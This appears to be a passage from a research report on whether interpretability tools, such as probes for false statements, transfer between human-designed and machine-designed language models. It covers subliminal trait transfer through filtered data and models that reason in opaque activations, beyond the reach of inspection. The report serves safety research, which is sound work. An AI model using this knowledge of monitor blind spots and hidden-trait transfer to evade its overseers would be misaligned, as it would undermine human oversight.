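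Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, show that subliminal learning doesn't strictly require a shared base model. They fine-tuned many students on number sequences from teachers that preferred a particular animal, varying one shared property at a time. They counted the students that preferred the animal more strongly than every control student did, and measured how much those students' probability of naming it had risen.

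| Teacher and student | Share of students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

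The transfer in every row is statistically distinguishable from noise, but it is far weaker between different models than within one. Pythia models that differ only in seed have similar nearest neighbours, so similar neighbours don't imply that a hidden trait will pass easily between two models. The gap was smaller for OLMo, with a median rise of 9.6 points within a model and 2.1 to 3.4 points between models.

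Traits passed more easily between different models when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from finished text. Students that shared the teacher's base model then had no consistent advantage. But the full set of probabilities includes those of animal names. When Tang and colleagues used only the teacher's ten or so most likely tokens and removed animal names, almost nothing passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one, while students that shared the teacher's base model still acquired some of its preference. Much of what passes between different models therefore seems to be ordinary information about the trait.

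Failed transfers between two models also need cautious interpretation, because they may come from the training settings. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depends on the size of the LoRA adapter and usually weakens or disappears if the system prompt changes between training and testing. They found no effect in Llama 3.1 and none with full fine-tuning, though Tang and colleagues got transfer with full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model.

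### What to expect of an untested model

A new language model will probably find many of the same questions hard. Usama and Chang's counts give a rough idea of how strong this pattern is. Of their 800 questions, 201 had four or fewer correct answers from the 14 models, compared with about 60 expected if each model had succeeded or failed independently at its own average accuracy. Some of this gap arises because some benchmarks are harder than others, but the models share that pattern too. A model's overall accuracy is harder to predict from its size or general design, since the four models from different developers listed at 7 billion parameters scored between 27.9% and 70.6%.

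The new model will also tend to choose the same wrong answers as other capable models, so checking its answers with another developer's model provides less independent evidence than it seems to. A team that relies on such a check can measure how often the two models agree on questions with known answers, counting only the ones both get wrong.

Results on other models are a reason to test a fine-tuned model for misbehaviour, but they don't establish how often it will misbehave. The test should compare the fine-tuned model with its earlier version and with a copy trained on harmless answers to the same prompts, and it should score several kinds of misbehaviour separately. When a model is trained on the outputs of another model that shares its base model, filtering the text doesn't reliably stop it from acquiring the other model's traits. Interpretability findings also need a separate check.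 If a probe detects a property in the new model, removing the corresponding direction and counting how many answers change will show whether the model uses that property.

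## Would convergence extend to systems designed by machines?

People designed the architectures and training recipes of almost all the networks compared so far. In a machine-designed system, an automated search or a group of AI agents makes some of these choices. Barez and colleagues write that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. With automated design, people no longer fully specify how models learn either. This should matter little if networks are similar because they learn from the same data, but it could matter a lot if they are similar because people keep building them in the same way. In that case, tools built on today's models might not work on future ones.

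### What machines now choose

Machines have been choosing architectures for some years, but their searches have recently become broader. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe ASI-ARCH, a system that proposes architectures, trains them, analyses the results and tries again. It searched linear-attention designs, which, like state-space models, keep a fixed-size summary instead of comparing every pair of tokens. In 1,773 experiments it found 105 architectures that the group calls state of the art. The best architecture's improvement over DeltaNet, an existing linear-attention model, was nearly three times that of Mamba-2.

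Language models can also set up a search that another program carries out. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model designs a starting architecture and a set of variations, work that people used to do, and a conventional algorithm searches through the variations.

Designs found in this way can vary a lot from one search to the next. *An Agentic AI Scientific Community for Automated Neural Operator Discovery* (2026) used agents to assemble networks that solve physics equations, with three random seeds per problem. For Darcy flow, which describes fluid moving through porous material, each of the three searches arranged the building blocks differently. The resulting networks had similar errors of 0.0091, 0.0095 and 0.0099.

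Machines also discover learning rules. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) presents DiscoRL, a reinforcement-learning rule found by an automated process. The rule determines what an agent trains towards, so it does the job of a hand-written loss. *OPTScientist* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used four language-model agents to search for optimizers. The agents combined parts from a predefined list, such as momentum, normalisation and the matrix updates that Muon uses, and could propose small additions to the list when the search stalled. The winning optimizer, RS-MR, starts from a Muon-like update, normalises it by row and adjusts its strength block by block. It beat Muon in the paper's own pretraining tests, but it updates only the weight matrices. AdamW, a standard human-designed optimizer, still handles the embeddings and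 the remaining parameters.

Agents now edit whole training recipes too. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents ran 1,197 trials on three small training tasks without human intervention during the search. They raised a small language model's score on a standard benchmark suite from 0.162 to 0.224, cut the training time of a fast image classifier by 4.6%, and lowered the error of a size-limited language model by 0.8%. The system kept improvements from only 45 trials. In *Athanor* (2026), agents trained a base model to the level of the developer's own instruction-tuned release.

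People still direct this work at the large developers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern" but said that people still set research priorities. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic reported that Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision.

### What anyone has measured

No published study appears to compare the representations of a machine-designed language model with those of a matched human-designed one, so the available evidence is indirect. Even for ordinary models, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists as open questions in what sense differently trained large models learn similar representations and which similarity measures stay stable when the training regime changes.

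Early work on automated search mostly compared designs by their wiring. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) measured how many connections and activation functions two generated architectures shared, and the difference in their accuracies. These comparisons don't show how the trained networks arrange their inputs. Pythia and Mamba, for example, have very different wiring, but an input's nearest neighbours are similar in both models' representations.

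*Teacher Guided Architecture Search* (Bashivan, 2018) measured activations, but used them to steer the search. It scored each candidate image network by its RSA similarity to a fixed, accurate "teacher" network and favoured the candidates that resembled the teacher. The search found a design about as good as those from earlier searches, using roughly a hundredth of the computation of standard architecture search. Similarity to a good network therefore predicted quality well enough to guide a search, as the Anna Karenina scenario would suggest. But the networks it found can't count as independent cases of convergence, because the search selected them for being similar to the teacher.

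*FlowGenesis* (Kazanskii, 2026), a more recent experiment, lets a small recurrent network change its own size. The network records each neuron's average activation on every batch of training examples. If the average keeps changing a lot from batch to batch, the neuron splits into two. If the average barely changes and the neuron is mostly inactive, the network removes it. Networks that started with different numbers of neurons approached similar final sizes on the same dataset, with comparable accuracy.

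This result suggests that the data influence a network's final capacity, but networks of the same size can still represent inputs differently. The final size also depends on the thresholds Kazanskii chose for splitting and removing neurons, and the signal partly reflects chance differences between batches.

The nearest evidence for optimizers comes from human-designed ones. *Frankenstein Optimizer* (2025) uses CKA to compare networks trained with its new optimizer and with the older RMSprop, which shows that the same comparison would be easy to run for RS-MR. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) trained small transformers to move around a cycle by various numbers of steps. A network can learn each step size separately or use one representation for all of them, which would let it handle step sizes it wasn't trained on. The results suggest that Muon, Adam and AdamW found the shared solution less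 readily than plain SGD. This depended on the loss, however, and with cross-entropy neither SGD nor Muon seemed to find it. An optimizer can thus affect which solution a network learns, as well as how evenly the network spreads its activations. RS-MR is a close relative of Muon and might have similar effects, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### From convergence to behaviour in four steps

Suppose a safety team has a probe that detects false statements in a Llama model and wants to use it on a machine-designed model. The argument that it will work has four links:

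| Link | Evidence from human-designed models | Evidence from machine-designed models |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The new model converges with known ones | Good within one modality, especially with the same training text | None direct |
| 2. It does so at the level the tool reads | Good for neighbours, moderate for features, weaker for distances and circuits | None |
| 3. The tool survives the move | Good for probes between three transformer families, mixed for steering vectors; mostly refitting for recurrent models | None |
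| 4. Behaviour follows | Weak: models share mistakes, but fine-tuning affects them very differently | None |

Each link depends on the ones before it. If the new model doesn't represent truth and falsehood in a way related to Llama's, a map between their activations will not produce a useful probe for the new model. If the models agree only on nearest neighbours, a high overlap is weak evidence that one direction separates true statements from false ones.

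Failures at the third link can be hard to notice. Both models might have a direction for truthfulness, but the team might convert the probe with the rule for steering vectors, or fit the map on text with too few false statements. The probe would still return a score for every input, so the team would need labelled examples from the new model to find out that the scores were wrong.

A probe can correctly identify what a model represents without that representation determining the model's answers. When Usama and Chang removed the directions their probes relied on, few answers changed. A machine-designed model could represent a statement as false and still make it, for reasons the probe doesn't measure.

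The links combine like probabilities:

P(all four hold) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × P(4, given 1, 2 and 3)

Made-up probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5 multiply to about 0.22. With these values, someone who was 90% sure that the new model converges with known ones would be only about 22% sure that a particular tool will predict its behaviour.

If the team refits the probe on the new model's own activations, links 1 to 3 matter much less. Refitting doesn't help with the last link, or with tools that depend on a part the new architecture lacks, such as those that read attention patterns.

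### Shared pressures or shared habits

Huh and colleagues attribute convergence mainly to data, tasks, capacity and simplicity, but they also name two causes that come from the people who build the models. The first is that researchers often aim for systems that imitate human reasoning and performance, which could steer networks towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. The second is the "hardware lottery", Sara Hooker's term for the tendency of ideas to succeed because they suit the available computers, whether or not they are better in general.

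If data and tasks cause convergence, systems designed by machines should also converge when they learn the same tasks from the same data. Brains provide some evidence for this because they are the main example of capable networks that people did not design. Huh and colleagues cite studies that found substantial alignment between artificial networks and brains, and suggest that similar tasks and data constrain both. Bashivan and colleagues found that an architecture search guided by measurements from about 300 neurons in the primate visual system produced an image classifier with a much lower error than a search guided by performance alone.

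The comparison with brains doesn't settle the matter, because it also reflects human preferences. Researchers train vision networks on tasks that people are good at, such as recognising everyday objects, and pay attention to the networks that do well on them. One study that Huh and colleagues cite found that training data had a large effect on how well a network matched the brain. A machine designer that chose unusual data or goals might therefore produce a network that resembles neither brains nor current models.

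Machine-designed systems still reflect human habits, because most of the designers are language models trained on human work. Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* that the architectures language models propose often follow a narrow set of patterns from their training data. Ning and colleagues report that their agents combined known techniques and proposed nothing as structurally new as the transformer once was. In *Athanor*, four copies of the same agent model settled on one recipe early and tested few alternatives. Researchers might mistake such agreement for evidence that the recipe is the natural one for the task, when the copies started from the same assumptions.

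Agents do not always produce similar designs. In one search for networks that solve physics equations, language-model agents found more varied designs than agents that followed fixed rules. But people had chosen the kinds of blocks the agents could combine, which limited how unfamiliar a design could be.

Machine designers also work with the same hardware as human designers. In one trial by Ning and colleagues, an agent noticed that a language model's attention layers ran on a slow routine. It changed the attention pattern so that the layers could use a faster routine, and in later trials the time saved was used to train on more text. This was a good decision under a fixed time limit, and a human engineer would have had the same incentive, but it made the design depend on which operations graphics processors run quickly.

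Automated searches may also put less task pressure on systems to converge. They usually optimise a single score under a tight budget, whereas Huh and colleagues expect convergence only in systems that must do well on many tasks. For example, one task that Ning and colleagues used rewarded only training speed once an image classifier reached 96% accuracy. If such a classifier represented images unusually, the narrow goal could be the cause, and a person optimising the same score might have produced similar representations.

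### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations make the same prediction for some systems and opposite predictions for others:

| System | If data and tasks cause convergence | If human habits and hardware cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer variant found by agents, trained on ordinary text | About as similar to human-designed transformers as they are to each other | The same, because the agents inherit the habits and use the same hardware |
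| Unfamiliar architecture, trained on the same text | Similar neighbours and many shared features, though distances may differ | Less similar the further the design departs from human practice |
| Familiar architecture, trained on very different data | Less similar, especially on inputs that only one model has learned about | Still fairly similar, because the design is the same |
| Model that reasons in activations instead of words | Similar where it reads the question and gives the answer, with more freedom in between | Dissimilar in between, unless developers adopt a common method |

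Transformer variants found by agents, which include RS-MR and most of the recipes agents have written, are the easiest systems to obtain. Testing them can't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict representations that match those of ordinary models. This is still good news for a team that only wants to know whether its tools will work, because either cause would favour transfer to such a system.

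Convergence in an unfamiliar architecture would be more informative than convergence in a familiar one. Mamba is the closest precedent. Its representations match those of Pythia, a transformer, well in their nearest neighbours and features, but differ in overall layout. This suggests that data and tasks drive convergence, but only partly, because people designed Mamba to run well on graphics processors and to do the same job as a transformer. The linear-attention designs from ASI-ARCH would be a somewhat stronger test, because a machine chose the details. A search that used no language model and started from a wide range of components would be stronger still.

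When training data are very different, the existing evidence again suggests that data and tasks are the main influence on representations, since the CIFAR networks shared an architecture but diverged in their later layers. However, a model trained on text written by other language models may differ little from its predecessors, because that text retains many of the statistics of human writing.

Reasoning in activations is the hardest case, because neither explanation gives much reason to expect the intermediate steps to converge. Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24. If it writes out its working, it may write that 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, which any other model can read. If it passes a list of numbers from one step to the next, it can store 340 and 68 in any code that its own later steps can decode, and another model could use a different code to reach the same answer of 408. Researchers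 would most need tools that read activations in such a system, since there would be no written reasoning to inspect, but a tool built for another model is also least likely to work there.

### A proposed test

This report proposes an experiment that none of the studies discussed here has run. It would train three designs on the same text: a standard transformer (T), a human-designed state-space model (S) and a machine-designed model (M). All three would have the same tokenizer, training objective, size and computing budget, and each would be trained from at least three random seeds. Because the search that produced M may have involved hundreds of trials, T and S should get a comparable amount of tuning. Otherwise the comparison would mix the effect of who designed a model with the effect of how well it performs.

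The important quantity is how much similarity falls when the design changes, compared with a change of seed alone. For T and M, with T′ and M′ as copies from other seeds and s as a similarity score, it is

design gap(T, M) = ½ [s(T, T′) + s(M, M′)] − s(T, M)

Suppose neighbour overlap is 0.60 between two copies of the transformer (T), 0.56 between two copies of the machine-designed model (M), and 0.50 between T and M. The gap is the average of the first two minus the third, or 0.58 − 0.50 = 0.08. If the gap between T and the state-space model (S), calculated the same way, were 0.10, M would be no further from T than another human design is. The comparison needs S because a gap of 0.08 means little without knowing how much human designs usually differ.

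The measurements follow the four links:

1. Calibrated similarity. Measure neighbour overlap and CKA at layers chosen in advance, with null calibration, on a small and a large collection of texts. Include untrained copies of each design as a baseline.
2. Stitching penalty. Join the middle layers of T and M in both directions, once with a stitching layer fitted to the receiving model's real activations and once with a layer trained to predict text. Compare the penalties with those between two seeds of one design, and check whether the receiving model's late layers get activations unlike their normal ones.
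3. Mapped tools. Fit maps between the models on neutral text, then convert a probe and a steering vector, each with its own rule. Compare them with tools built directly on M, and with tools converted by a map fitted on mismatched texts.
4. Behaviour. Count how often the models choose the same answer when both are wrong, remove the probe's direction from M and count the changed answers, and give all the models the same narrow fine-tuning to see whether they misbehave in similar ways.

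The team could use the pattern of results to locate a failure. If CKA is low but the converted probe works, the models probably share features but stretch the corresponding directions by different amounts, and the team can use the probe despite the low score. If similarity and stitching look good but the probe fails, the map or its training text is the first thing to check. If only the behavioural test fails, the team could use converted tools to read the model's activations but shouldn't rely on them to predict its behaviour.

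The experimenters would also have to vary the designer to distinguish shared pressures from shared habits. They could compare designs from language-model agents, designs from a search algorithm that never used a language model, and randomly assembled designs that reach the same accuracy. If all three are about equally similar to the transformer, human habits are an unlikely cause. If similarity falls as the designs move away from human practice, habits explain at least part of the similarity. Training each design on a second, very different body of text would show whether changing the data matters more than changing the designer.

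Each search should run several times, because different seeds can lead to different designs. Ten trained copies of one architecture are only one example of what the search produces. The experimenters would also have to exclude searches like Bashivan's that reward similarity to an existing network.

The experiment could use models with around 160 million parameters, the size at which Wang and colleagues compared Mamba and Pythia, to limit the compute needed. If the capacity hypothesis is right, a large gap at that size might shrink in larger models, so the experiment should include a second size of a billion parameters or more.
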